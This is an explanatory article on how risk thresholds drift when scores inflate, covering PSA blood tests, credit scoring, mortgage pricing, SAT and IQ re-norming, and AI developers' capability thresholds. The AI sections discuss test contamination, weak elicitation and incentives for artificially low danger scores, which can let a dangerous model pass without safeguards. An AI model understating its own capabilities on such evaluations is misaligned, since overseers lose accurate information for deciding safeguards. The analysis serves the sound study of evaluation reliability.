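# Re-norming Risk Thresholds after Score Inflation: Credit Scores, Grades, Bond Ratings and AI Capability Evaluations

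## What is score inflation, and what does it do to a risk threshold?

A risk threshold is a point on a measuring scale at which a decision changes. A lender approves applicants above a certain credit score, a university admits students above a certain mark, and a doctor orders more tests when a blood reading passes a certain level. They use these numbers to judge things that are harder to observe, such as whether the borrower will repay, the student will cope or the patient is ill. Score inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in what people use them to measure. It is one form of scale drift, which is any change over time, up or down, in what a given score means. If the scale drifts and the threshold stays where it is, decisions change without anyone intending it. Lenders, examiners and bond-rating agencies have had to deal with this problem. AI companies now face it too, because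 they have tied some of their safety measures to how their models perform on tests of dangerous abilities.

### A blood test with a line at 4

Doctors screen men for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. The score is the reading, the scale is nanograms per milliliter, and the threshold is the reading at which a doctor considers a biopsy. *Interassay Variability and Clinical Implications of Five Different Prostate-specific Antigen Assays* (Kaufmann, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual threshold of 4 to a 1986 study by Hybritech, the first manufacturer of the test. The number 4 matters only because of how often men with such readings turn out to have cancer. That rate is the threshold's anchor, the fact outside the score that gives the threshold its meaning.

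In 1999 the World Health Organization introduced reference standards for PSA tests, and readings for the same men typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. An old reading of 4 became roughly 3.1, so a doctor who wanted to biopsy the same patients as before had to lower the biopsy threshold to 3.1.

Not every manufacturer followed. Kaufmann and colleagues ran blood from 76 men through five current tests. Abbott's test read on average 15.2 percent lower than Roche's, yet both companies gave 4 as their limit. A man who scores 4.5 on the Roche test would score about 3.8 on Abbott's and drop below the line. Beckman's test read lower still, 20.7 percent under Roche's, but Beckman's limit was 3.1, and the same man would clear it at about 3.6. (These are averages; individual readings scattered quite widely around them.)

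### Four kinds of anchor

The PSA threshold is based on an observed outcome, and so is a credit cut-off, which a lender ties to the share of borrowers at that score who default. Sometimes the threshold is itself a rate of outcomes, with no score involved. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Observed outcomes are the most direct basis available for a threshold, but people must first make the loans or fly the planes and count the defaults or failures.

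Many tests use a reference population instead. The National Academies' *Glossary* calls a test norm-referenced when people interpret its scores by comparing them with those of a specified group. *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) reports that for decades a score of 500 on the SAT, the American college admission test, meant the average of slightly more than 10,000 people who took it in 1941. By 1990 a far larger and more varied group was taking the test, but they were still being compared with people who had left school half a century earlier. Summarizing a 1961 review of the scale, Dorans concedes that any reference population eventually loses its meaning.

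An examiner can set a passing score from a description of the required ability, called a criterion, instead of comparing candidates with one another. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) explains the usual procedure for licensing exams and school proficiency tests. A panel of judges states what a competent candidate knows and can do, then looks for the questions and the score that correspond to that statement. The passing score does not change when a later generation is better prepared. Its weak point is that it depends on the panel's judgment, since the description does not specify a score.

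The remaining anchor is a base year, as in a price index. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the "baseline of tools available in 2021". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces the threshold. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from rising as tools improve, but testers must reconstruct conditions that lie further back every year.

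### Why scores rise

Suppose an average score rises eight points in a decade. The simplest explanation is a real change in what the score measures, such as students knowing more or borrowers becoming more reliable. In that case the scores have not inflated, and a threshold based on a criterion or an outcome does not need to be adjusted.

Scores can also rise because the measurement has become easier or because people have learned to game it. Daniel Koretz, a Harvard researcher on testing, told Education Week (2008), "Improving performance on the familiar but not the unfamiliar is score inflation." Students who have drilled on the format of last year's paper will do well on this year's but badly on a fresh test of the same subject, so a fresh test exposes the problem. This can happen without anyone cheating. In 2016 the College Board, which runs the SAT, changed the test in several ways, including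 removing the penalty for wrong answers. The average reading score was 495 in 2015 and 533 in 2017, and Hatfield (2026), in *For the 100th anniversary of the SAT*, warns readers not to compare the two. The scores alone do not show how much of the 38-point rise, if any, came from better reading.

The hardest explanation to spot is a change in how scores relate to outcomes. Borrowers may have become as careful as their higher scores suggest, while a recession takes away the jobs they needed to repay their loans. Scores then rise while defaults stay the same, which looks exactly like inflation even though the scores measure borrowers' habits accurately. A second test of those habits would only confirm the first, so the lender has to wait to see how many borrowers default.

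### How an AI company uses a threshold

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published statement of which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards and what the developer will do when a model has them. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, for instance the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models, typically during training and before and after release, and compares the results with the threshold. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) more closely against theft and add protections against misuse before release. Nine policies also set conditions for halting a release if the protections are not ready. California's Senate Bill 53 requires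 large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds.

In AI evaluations, a test score stands in for an ability, which in turn stands in for a risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, acknowledges that capabilities are an indirect proxy for risk but defends using them because they are easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because estimates of the risk itself are still highly unreliable.

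The link between score and ability can break, and so can the link between ability and risk. If test questions have leaked into the training data (contamination), the score rises without any gain in ability. If attackers get better equipment, or defenders better protection, the risk changes even though the ability stays the same. A lender who suspects this second problem can check how many of its loans have defaulted. AI developers have no comparable record, and the Frontier Model Forum lists the lack of historical data among the reasons why risk thresholds are hard to set for AI. A broken link between ability and risk could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

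### Why the same error costs a lender and an AI developer differently

A high credit score indicates low risk, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities indicates high risk. In a hypothetical example, scores run from 0 to 100, the risk threshold is 50, and an observer can see the true value behind each score.

| Case | True value | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower | 45 | 53 | The lender accepts someone it should refuse |
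| Borrower | 55 | 45 | The lender refuses someone it should accept |
| AI model | 45 | 53 | A harmless model sets off a false alarm |
| AI model | 55 | 45 | A dangerous model passes without the safeguards it needs |

Score errors shift results across a threshold in the same way in lending and in AI capability testing. If the threshold is 50 and every score is eight points too high, everyone with a true value from 42 up to just under 50 is misclassified. If every score is ten points too low, the mistakes fall on those from 50 up to just under 60. However, inflation is the worse error for lenders, while understatement is worse for capability tests. A lender who accepts a borrower with a true value of 45 may lose the whole loan, but one who refuses a borrower with a true value of 55 loses only the interest. A developer whose harmless model scores 53 spends time and money on protections the model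 did not need, but one whose dangerous model scores 45 may release a model that gives anyone who asks help with a biological weapon.

Inflated danger scores can still do harm. After a few false alarms, a developer will be tempted to discount high scores or raise the threshold, and the next model to score 53 may really be as dangerous as that score indicates.

Incentives make the problem worse for both credit scores and AI evaluations, but in opposite directions. Borrowers want high scores, and some will find ways to get them. A developer with a capability threshold in its policy saves money and time when its model scores low. One argument against risk thresholds listed by Koessler and colleagues is that they may reward artificially low estimates of risk, and capability tests probably have the same weakness. Scores can also be too low by accident, because a model shows its full ability only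 if testers draw it out with good prompts, tools and computing time. This work is called elicitation, and METR found commitments to it in seven of the twelve policies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that companies may underestimate the risk of cyberattacks if their tests leave out what an expert attacker could do with the model.

### Equating, recalibrating, re-norming and moving the line

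People often use these words interchangeably, and the differences matter for anyone trying to judge whether a threshold still does its job.

Equating works out which score on one version of a test corresponds to a given score on another, so that a harder paper does not penalize those who happened to sit it. The simplest method matches averages and spreads in the same population. A score *x* on version X becomes

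mean of Y + (*x* − mean of X) × (standard deviation of Y ÷ standard deviation of X).

If X has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8, and Y a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of 10, then a 48 on X counts as a 54 on Y. Moses sets strict requirements for this, including that both versions measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. Testing programs rarely meet them perfectly. Even perfect equating only preserves the existing scale. From the early 1940s to 1995, the College Board linked each new edition of the SAT to the old scale, so a 500 kept the same meaning but became less and less useful.

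Re-norming resets a score scale against a new reference population, though some writers use the term loosely for any reset that restores a score's meaning. The College Board re-normed the SAT in 1995, replacing the 1941 reference group with students from 1990. When the Board announced the plan, Diegmueller (1994) reported that a student who would have scored 420 on the verbal section would now score 500 with the same knowledge. A college with a cut-off of 420 therefore had to raise it to 500 to admit the same applicants.

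Recalibration corrects either the readings or the table that translates them into risks, using an outside standard. The World Health Organization's reference material corrected PSA readings. A lender corrects the table by recalculating the default rate for each score.

Moving a threshold does not change the scale, and the move alone does not show whether anyone's tolerance for risk has changed. Lowering the PSA limit from 4 to 3.1 after readings had dropped kept the old standard, but the same change without the drop would have sent more men to biopsy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. To judge any such update, readers need to know what risk the old threshold represented and whether the new one represents the same risk. If it does, the developer has re-anchored the threshold by tying it to its original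 risk again.

Re-norming needs particular care on a scale where high means dangerous. The CDC, the US public health agency, publishes growth charts on which a child above the 95th percentile for body mass index counts as having obesity. For its 2000 charts, the CDC left out the weights of children aged six and over from a 1988 to 1994 survey because obesity had become more common among them. Including those weights would have raised the 95th percentile and classed fewer children as obese, even though no child weighed less. For most children, the charts therefore still rest on measurements from 1963 to 1980. The drawback is that so many children were later so far above the old range that the CDC had to add new percentiles at the top.

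Most AI developers have done the opposite, at least in how they word their thresholds. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, most frontier safety policies define thresholds by what a new model adds to existing AI systems, rather than to what people could do without AI. Each release then becomes part of the reference population for the next, so a series of small increases can each pass even if their total would have crossed the original threshold.

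## How does credit scoring keep a cut-off tied to the same risk?

Most US lenders use credit scores from FICO (the Fair Isaac Corporation), which launched its best-known score in 1989, or from VantageScore, which the three national credit bureaus created in 2006. Both companies calculate a score, usually between 300 and 850, from a person's credit file, the bureaus' record of loans, balances and missed payments. Neither company promises that a given score will always represent the same risk, so the lender has to keep its cut-off tied to the risk it intended.

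### From odds to points

The odds of repayment are the number of borrowers who pay for every one who defaults. Default usually means falling at least 90 days behind within the next year or two. At odds of 30 to 1, one borrower in 31 defaults, or 3.2 percent. Scorecard builders commonly convert odds to points on a logarithmic scale:

score = offset + (P / ln 2) × ln(odds)

Here P is the number of points that doubles the odds, ln is the natural logarithm, and the offset shifts all scores up or down into a convenient range.

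If P = 20 and a score of 660 means odds of 30 to 1, then P / ln 2 is 28.85 and the offset is about 562. A score of 680 then means odds of 60 to 1, and 640 means 15 to 1. Credit scores differ in how many points double the odds. In a conceptual example from FICO, the odds are 3 to 1 at 620 and 10 to 1 at 660, or about 23 points per doubling.

Suppose the economy weakens and the odds at every score fall by a third. The odds at 660 are now 20 to 1, and 4.8 percent of borrowers at that score default instead of 3.2 percent. To get back to 30 to 1, the lender must raise its cut-off by 28.85 × ln(1.5), or 11.7 points, to about 672. A lender with a cut-off at 620 or 700 would have to raise it by the same amount.

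That result holds only if the slope stays the same. Suppose the odds at 660 fall to 20 to 1 as before, but doubling them now takes 25 points instead of 20.

| Old cut-off | Odds before | Odds now | Score with the old odds | Move needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 7.5 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 | 625 | 5 points |
| 660 | 30 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 675 | 15 points |
| 700 | 120 to 1 | 61 to 1 | 725 | 25 points |

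If this lender raised every cut-off by 12 points, it would turn away borrowers near 620 whom it used to accept, and near 700 it would still be taking more risk than before. It therefore has to re-estimate the odds at each score where it makes a decision.

### How far the odds have moved

Both companies publish evidence that the odds of default at a given score change considerably. For *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”* (2023), VantageScore grouped consumers into score bands, mostly 20 points wide, and followed each group for two years. People scored in March 2009, during the Great Recession, defaulted far more often than people with the same scores in later years. Default rates within bands then fell with each successive group scored in September 2017, 2018 and 2019. They rose for the group scored in September 2020 but stayed below the 2017 and 2018 levels.

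FICO describes a similar pattern as "FICO drift", a term its staff heard from investors. On existing credit card accounts, the odds of repayment at a given score peaked in the first years of the pandemic, when stimulus payments and lenders' concessions pushed defaults to historic lows. The odds later fell back toward pre-pandemic levels. FICO adds that the slope is still steep, meaning that high scorers still repay far more reliably than low scorers. That doesn't establish whether the slope has changed, which a lender with several cut-offs needs to know.

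A cut-off can come to represent a different level of risk even when scores are falling. Between April 2008 and April 2010, the share of consumers scoring 800 or more fell from nearly 19 percent to under 18 percent, and FICO (2010) reported that repayment at a given score had also changed as the economy slumped. Scores should fall when risk rises, but lenders still could not assume that a score of 700 carried the same risk as it had a year earlier.

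During the pandemic, forbearance let people with mortgages and student loans postpone payments. VantageScore says this lowered default rates in every band, while many people's scores rose because they had more disposable income and paid off debt. Since borrowers could not miss payments they did not owe, forbearance distorted both the scores and the default rates that lenders use to check them. A lender who recalculated its odds from 2020 and 2021 defaults would have found that its cut-off looked safe. VantageScore expected the end of student-loan forbearance to lower scores and sharply raise delinquencies for millions of people. These explanations and forecasts come from a vendor, and it is hard to say how much of the pandemic drift came from forbearance and how much from stimulus money.

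There is better independent evidence from the previous crisis. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, tested a widely used score on the credit files of a million US households from 2004 to 2015. They measured how well it ranked borrowers by the chance that one who repaid had a higher score than one who defaulted. That chance averaged about 85 percent but dropped notably in 2007–2009. They also cite earlier work showing a marked rise in mortgage delinquencies among high scorers in those years. If the odds of repayment fell most at the top of the scale, the slope relating scores to odds had flattened, and a lender could not have corrected its cut-offs by moving them all by the same number of points.

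### Inflation, or just the economy?

The average FICO score had reached a record 704 by 2019, about 20 points higher than a decade before, according to *Is the strong economy creating credit score inflation?* (Scott, 2019). Analysts at Goldman Sachs and Moody's Analytics thought part of the rise did not reflect better creditworthiness. The Los Angeles Times reported their argument, including a Moody's count of about 15 million more consumers above 740 than in 2006 and about 15 million fewer below 660. Cris deRitis, deputy chief economist at Moody's Analytics, argued that a long expansion had raised people's scores without changing their habits, so someone whose score had risen from 550 to 650 since the recession might again repay like a 550 borrower once jobs became scarce.

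FICO flatly denied that its scores had inflated. It said the score ranks borrowers at one point in time and was never a fixed estimate of risk. The risk at a given score changes because of factors outside the credit file, such as unemployment, house prices, longer loan terms and higher debts relative to income. VantageScore makes much the same argument and adds that inflation tends to persist, whereas the risk at a given score falls in good times and rises in bad ones.

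Both companies sell scores and have an obvious interest in this answer. It is partly right. A higher average score does not prove inflation, because people really may have fewer missed payments and lower debts. The critics also leaned on some weak evidence. One of their figures was that more than seven million auto loans were at least 90 days late at the end of 2018, which is a count, and counts grow when more people borrow. Late payments had also risen by 81 percent since 2011 among subprime auto loans packaged into securities, but S&P Global Ratings blamed looser lending standards, which is FICO's explanation. (DeRitis told Scott that lenders had not relaxed their standards. If that was so, the critics' explanation gains ground.)

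The companies' own evidence is also incomplete. FICO points to its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of people who default and people who do not. It had been stable for more than six years and was slightly higher than ten years earlier. But this statistic measures how well scores rank borrowers, not whether a cut-off still carries the same risk. In the worked example above, the odds fell by a third at every score and the order of borrowers did not change, so the statistic would hardly have moved while the lender's default rate at the cut-off rose by half. The claim that ranking holds up through the cycle is also hard to reconcile with the drop that Albanesi and Vamossy found in 2007–2009, although they do not name the score they tested and it may not be the version FICO measured.

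VantageScore's falling default rates for 2017 to 2019 do not clearly refute the critics' claim that a given score was getting riskier, because the company followed each group for two years, and the later groups' follow-up overlapped with the pandemic. The people scored in September 2019 spent most of those two years in the pandemic, with forbearance and stimulus checks, and the 2018 group spent its last six months there. Around the time of the dispute, FICO conceded that the risk at a given score on credit cards was higher than several years earlier.

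The next downturn came in 2020, but it was not a fair test of DeRitis's prediction because government relief pushed defaults down instead of up.

Whoever was right, a lender with a fixed cut-off is approving riskier people than it intended. The cause matters later, because drift from the business cycle will probably reverse, and a lender that raises its cut-off in a recession and leaves it there will then refuse good customers. VantageScore warns lenders against both failing to adjust and overreacting.

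### What lenders do about it

The basic method is validation, which means comparing a model's predictions with what borrowers did. The lender groups its past loans by score, counts the defaults in each group, recalculates the odds and moves the cut-off to the score that now has the acceptable odds. Investors can check bond ratings in the same way, using the default rate of each grade. Validation lags, however, because defaults take time to appear. If the lender counts them over two years, the newest group it can use was scored two years ago, possibly in a different economy. FICO therefore advises lenders to consider where the economy is heading as well as how their past loans performed.

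Before changing a score or a cut-off, a lender can also look at the applicants who would get a different decision. Those who fail under the old rule but would pass under the new one are called swap-ins, and those who pass now but would fail are called swap-outs. If the change is an improvement, the swap-ins should repay better than the swap-outs.

In a published example, FICO researchers van Dijk and Franco compared three-month-old scores with fresh ones on a national sample of credit card accounts, using a cut-off of 670. With fresh scores, 2.5 percent of accounts moved above the cut-off and 1.7 percent moved below it. Over the next 24 months, 15.5 accounts repaid for every default among those that moved above, compared with only 5.7 among those that moved below. Per thousand accounts, a lender using fresh scores would accept 25 it would have refused, of which about 1.5 default, and refuse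 17 it would have accepted, of which about 2.5 default. It would have eight more customers and about one fewer default. FICO has an interest in this result because it sells fresh scores, but any lender with the data can repeat the calculation. The same method works equally well for comparing two scoring models.

Keeping a cut-off tied to the same risk is harder with real applicants, because a lender sees how its own customers repay but not how the people it refused would have repaid. Van Dijk and Franco avoided this problem by studying people who already had cards and counting defaults on any of their debts. A lender considering a lower cut-off has to buy similar data from a credit bureau, or approve some applicants below the current cut-off and wait to see whether they repay.

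Lenders can also rely less on the score. Marty Young, a Goldman Sachs analyst, warned in the Los Angeles Times article that models based on the credit score alone might be understating risk, and large banks already included many other factors. Fannie Mae is one of the two government-sponsored companies that buy most ordinary US mortgages from lenders. According to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*, its automated system dropped the minimum score of 620 for new applications from November 16, 2025, and now judges the whole application. That removes the drifting cut-off, but the same problem can return if the system's formula gives the score a fixed weight.

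Another option is to refit the whole model often, and Albanesi and Vamossy's study offers some support for this. They built a model from the same kind of credit-file data and retrained it for each quarter on data from two years earlier. Its ranking accuracy was about 91 percent and stayed stable through the crisis. Their method is also more flexible than a conventional scorecard, so frequent refitting may explain only part of this result.

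US supervisors now put less pressure on banks to validate their models. In its reply to critics, FICO cites SR 11-7, guidance from 2011, as requiring lenders to do this every year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The new guidance still covers validation and comparing predictions with outcomes, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas DeRitis thought the danger from drifting scores was greatest at smaller,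 less sophisticated lenders.

### Putting a second score into the mortgage market

Drift changes a scale slowly, but in 2026 the US mortgage market added a second scale within a few months, and someone had to decide which new scores matched which old ones.

For decades, Fannie Mae and its counterpart Freddie Mac accepted only older FICO models, known together as Classic FICO. Fannie Mae opened a newer model, VantageScore 4.0, to all its lenders on September 9, 2026, after a pilot with about 50 of them (*VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability*, 2026). VantageScore 4.0 uses trended data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time. The lender chooses the model for each loan but must use the same one for every borrower on that loan.

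Both companies charge an upfront fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and on the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026), issued the same day, set every VantageScore row exactly 20 points above the Classic FICO row with the same fee, so a borrower with a VantageScore of 720 paid the same as one with a FICO score of 700. This is the crudest form of what exam boards call equating, with one constant added across the whole scale. As with the 12-point shift above, it can be right everywhere only if the two scores have the same slope.

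The translation lasted about three weeks. From October 1, both scores used the existing Classic FICO grid, without the 20-point adjustment. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that Bill Pulte, who heads the agency that regulates both companies, said that two separate grids made "zero sense" and that the change followed feedback from lenders and consumers. Separate grids do make sense, however, if the same number stands for different odds of default on the two scales. If the 20-point adjustment was correct, VantageScore borrowers now pay less for the same risk, and if it was not, they had been overpaying. Determining which is true requires default rates, and Pulte's stated reasons did not include any.

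An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. On a $400,000 loan to buy a home, for 80 percent of its value, the basic fee for such a borrower would be:

| Score the lender uses | September 9 grids | Single grid from October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO, 642 | 2.25% ($9,000) | 2.25% ($9,000) |
| VantageScore 4.0, 708 | 1.75% ($7,000) | 1.375% ($5,500) |

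The 66-point gap is far more than 20, so even a constant that was right on average would misprice many individuals. Some borrowers differ in the other direction. People with long credit histories can score lower on VantageScore 4.0 than on Classic FICO, according to a loan originator with 23 years' experience in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026).

This would matter less if every lender had to use the same model, but lenders can use whichever score is higher. Imagine two equally risky borrowers, one with a FICO score of 690 and a VantageScore of 710, the other with the reverse. Under either model alone, their average is 700. If the lender picks the higher score for each, the average is 710, even though neither borrower has become more likely to repay. This is score inflation in the strict sense, and it can happen even if both models are excellent.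 Milliman, an actuarial firm, studied mortgages that had both scores and warned that lender choice could leave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with more risk in each score range and lower fees to cover it. It proposes raising the fees until a given pool of loans brings in the same total as before, after allowing for the shift in scores and default rates.

Mortgage insurers cover part of the loss when a borrower with a small down payment defaults. Fannie Mae's *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01* (2026) has one table of required assets for loans scored with Classic FICO and another for loans scored with VantageScore 4.0. However, an insurer that receives both scores may choose which to use, so it too can pick the more favorable one. Another change under discussion would let lenders order two credit reports instead of three. *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge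 debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that Bank of America Securities found this raises scores under either model.

Lenders have taken up the new score quickly. VantageScore reports that its share of newly securitized mortgages rose from 5 percent in September to more than 20 percent in October (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). It is unclear how much of this growth comes from better prediction and how much from lower fees.

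The data needed for a proper translation exist. Freddie Mac's *Historical FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 Credit Scores Now Available* (2026) announced past scores from both newer models, and Once reports that the FICO 10T release covers loans acquired between April 2013 and September 2025. An analyst can match those scores to what the borrowers later did, find the odds at each score on each model, and identify which scores carry the same risk. But an analyst cannot use past loans to measure the effect of letting lenders choose a model, because those lenders had no choice. That evidence has to come from new loans, and those made under the single grid in October 2026 will not have a two-year default record until October 2028. The target date for opening the market fully to FICO 10T, the next new score, is a month earlier.

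## How have exams, intelligence tests and university grades been re-set?

Fannie Mae briefly converted one credit score into another by adding 20 points at every level. Exam boards have to convert scores whenever they set a new exam, and they usually have better evidence for the conversion because they can give last year's and this year's candidates some of the same questions.

### Equating with shared questions

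An exam board that reuses last year's paper will test some candidates who have already seen it. If it writes a new one, it has to work out how much of any change in scores comes from the candidates and how much from the paper, so it gives both years' candidates a set of shared questions, called an anchor test. Moses lists this design as the one for groups that may differ in ability.

Suppose last year's candidates took form X and this year's took form Y:

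| Group | Average on its own form | Average on the shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 50 (form X) | 20 |
| This year | 56 (form Y) | 21 |

In both groups the standard deviation is 10 on the form and 4 on the shared questions. One method, the subject of Brennan (2022), in *Chained Linear Equating*, links Y to the shared questions in this year's group, then links the shared questions to X in last year's group:

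shared score = 21 + (4 ÷ 10) × (Y − 56)

X = 50 + (10 ÷ 4) × (shared score − 20)

A 56 on Y corresponds to 21 on the shared questions, which corresponds to 52.5 on X. Combining the two lines gives X = Y − 3.5. Of the six-point rise in the average, 2.5 points come from better candidates and 3.5 from an easier paper. A pass mark of 60 on X therefore becomes 63.5 on Y.

The correction is the same at every score only because both forms have a standard deviation of 10. If form Y's were 12, the pass mark would have to be 65.

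The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, explains that the method assumes the shared questions capture the whole difference in ability between the groups. Suppose the two groups are equally able, and this year's average on the shared questions rose to 21 only because the questions leaked. Then the whole six-point rise comes from the easier paper, and the pass mark should be 66. The board would still calculate 63.5 and pass candidates who should have failed. Many testing programs now use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question separately, but they still need shared questions or comparable groups to connect two papers.

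### Koretz's audit tests

Equating corrects for easier exam papers but not for coaching on a familiar format. Daniel Koretz looked for coaching by comparing gains on a high-stakes test with gains on an audit test, a separate test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to prepare for.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third graders in a large, poor urban school district. When the district switched to a new mathematics test, the average score fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got to know the test. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which teachers had stopped preparing for. These pupils scored about half a year below those who had taken it when the district still used it. The recovery on the new test therefore seems to have come mostly from familiarity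 with that test.

Education Week reported that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's own test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for pupils or schools.

The fullest figures come from Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test to graduate and the state judged schools on the results. The state used trial questions to link each year's test to the next, so easier papers probably do not explain the large gains. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared fourth-grade reading scores in 1994 and 1998. White pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations on the state test but only 0.13, about two-fifths as much, on NAEP, the audit test. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state test, while pupils of color as a group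 gained 0.15 on NAEP.

The researchers used standard deviations because pass rates can be misleading. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone gains 0.2 standard deviations, a pass rate of 50 percent rises to 58 percent, but a pass rate of 10 percent rises only to 14 percent.

Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools' average scores on the researchers' written mathematics test correlated strongly with their averages on a hands-on science test (0.71), but hardly at all with their averages on the state's mathematics test (0.02). The schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers declined to generalize from them.

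Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that we should expect pupils to improve more on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a generic one. That may explain part of the gap in Texas, but it is a weaker objection to the 1991 study, whose audit test the district itself had used. Brian Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* also found considerable inflation in several states.

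Part of an inflated score gain can be real. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, review studies of the 2001 federal law that made states judge schools by test scores. One study found that the law raised elementary mathematics scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation on NAEP itself. Another followed Texas pupils from the 1990s into adulthood. Pupils at high schools at risk of being labeled low-performing were later more likely to finish college and earned more at 25. In higher-performing schools the effect was negative, apparently because those schools moved weak pupils into categories exempt from the test. Adult outcomes like these are the closest thing schools have to a lender's record of defaults, but they take much longer to collect.

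Audit tests also have weaknesses. Pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count, and the audit test may cover different material from the high-stakes test. Koretz later proposed mixing unfamiliar audit questions into the high-stakes test. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports three trials on tests with known inflation, in which the audit questions often but not always worked as expected.

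### Recentring the SAT

By the time the College Board re-normed the SAT in 1995, the average verbal and mathematics scores had drifted by different amounts. In 1994 the average was 423 on the verbal section and 479 on mathematics, so a student who scored 450 on both was above average in verbal and below average in mathematics. The re-norming put both averages close to 500.

The change in verbal scores varied along the scale, so a college could not adjust its verbal cut-off by adding the 80 points that turned a 420 into a 500. According to the Board's conversion table, an old verbal score of 600 became 670, and 700 became 760. Old scores from 730 upward all became 800, so a college that had required 750 on the verbal section could no longer apply the same standard. Mathematics scores changed less, and a 600 stayed a 600.

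Some critics accused the Board of hiding a decline in students' ability. That complaint is mostly unfounded, because anyone could use the published table to convert new averages back to the old scale and see the decline, except at the very top. The Board was re-setting a scale for ranking applicants, so it did not have to decide what a student with a score of 500 should be able to do.

### IQ tests and the line at 70

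IQ tests are also scored against a reference population. Publishers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 for a sample of people tested when the test is new. Through much of the twentieth century, average performance in the United States rose by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so people scored higher on tests with older norms. The rate probably varies with age and ability level. Publishers issue a harder test every 15 to 20 years to bring the average back to 100, as Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* explains.

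A few IQ points make little difference near the average, but they matter much more at 70, the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. On fresh norms, about 2.3 percent of people score below 70. If everyone's score then rises by five points, only 1 percent do. More than half the people who would have scored below the cutoff no longer do, although their standing relative to everyone else is unchanged.

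Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003), in *The Flynn Effect and U.S. Policies*, looked for this effect in special-education records from nine sites around the country. Children with scores around or somewhat below the line lost an average of 5.6 points when psychologists retested them on a newly normed test. They were also more likely to be diagnosed with intellectual disability than similar children retested on the old test, so the change of norms is a better explanation than a decline in the children's ability. The drop is about what the Flynn effect predicts, since 0.3 points a year over the 17 years between the 1974 and 1991 versions of the main American IQ test for children comes to 5.1 points. Diagnoses reached a low near the end of each version's use and rebounded when the next one came out, so a child's access to special education depended partly on the year the child was tested.

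The same cutoff can decide whether a state may execute someone. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) traces the law from *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), in which the Supreme Court barred the execution of intellectually disabled people and left the definition largely to the states. Florida refused to consider further evidence from anyone who scored above 70. The Court struck down that rule in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), writing that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number." Courts must treat a score as a range that allows for measurement error, commonly about five points either way, and must let a person who scores 75 or below present evidence of how well they cope with daily life.

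*Hall* deals with random error, which can raise or lower a score, whereas old norms raise every score. Suppose a prisoner scores 78 on a test with 17-year-old norms, which gives a range of 73 to 83, all above 70. Correcting for the norms lowers the score to about 73 and the range to 68 to 78, so the prisoner can present other evidence. American courts disagree about whether to make this correction. Kentucky's supreme court refused in 2005 because state law sets the limit at 70. In 2010, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama upheld a ruling that had taken old norms into account.

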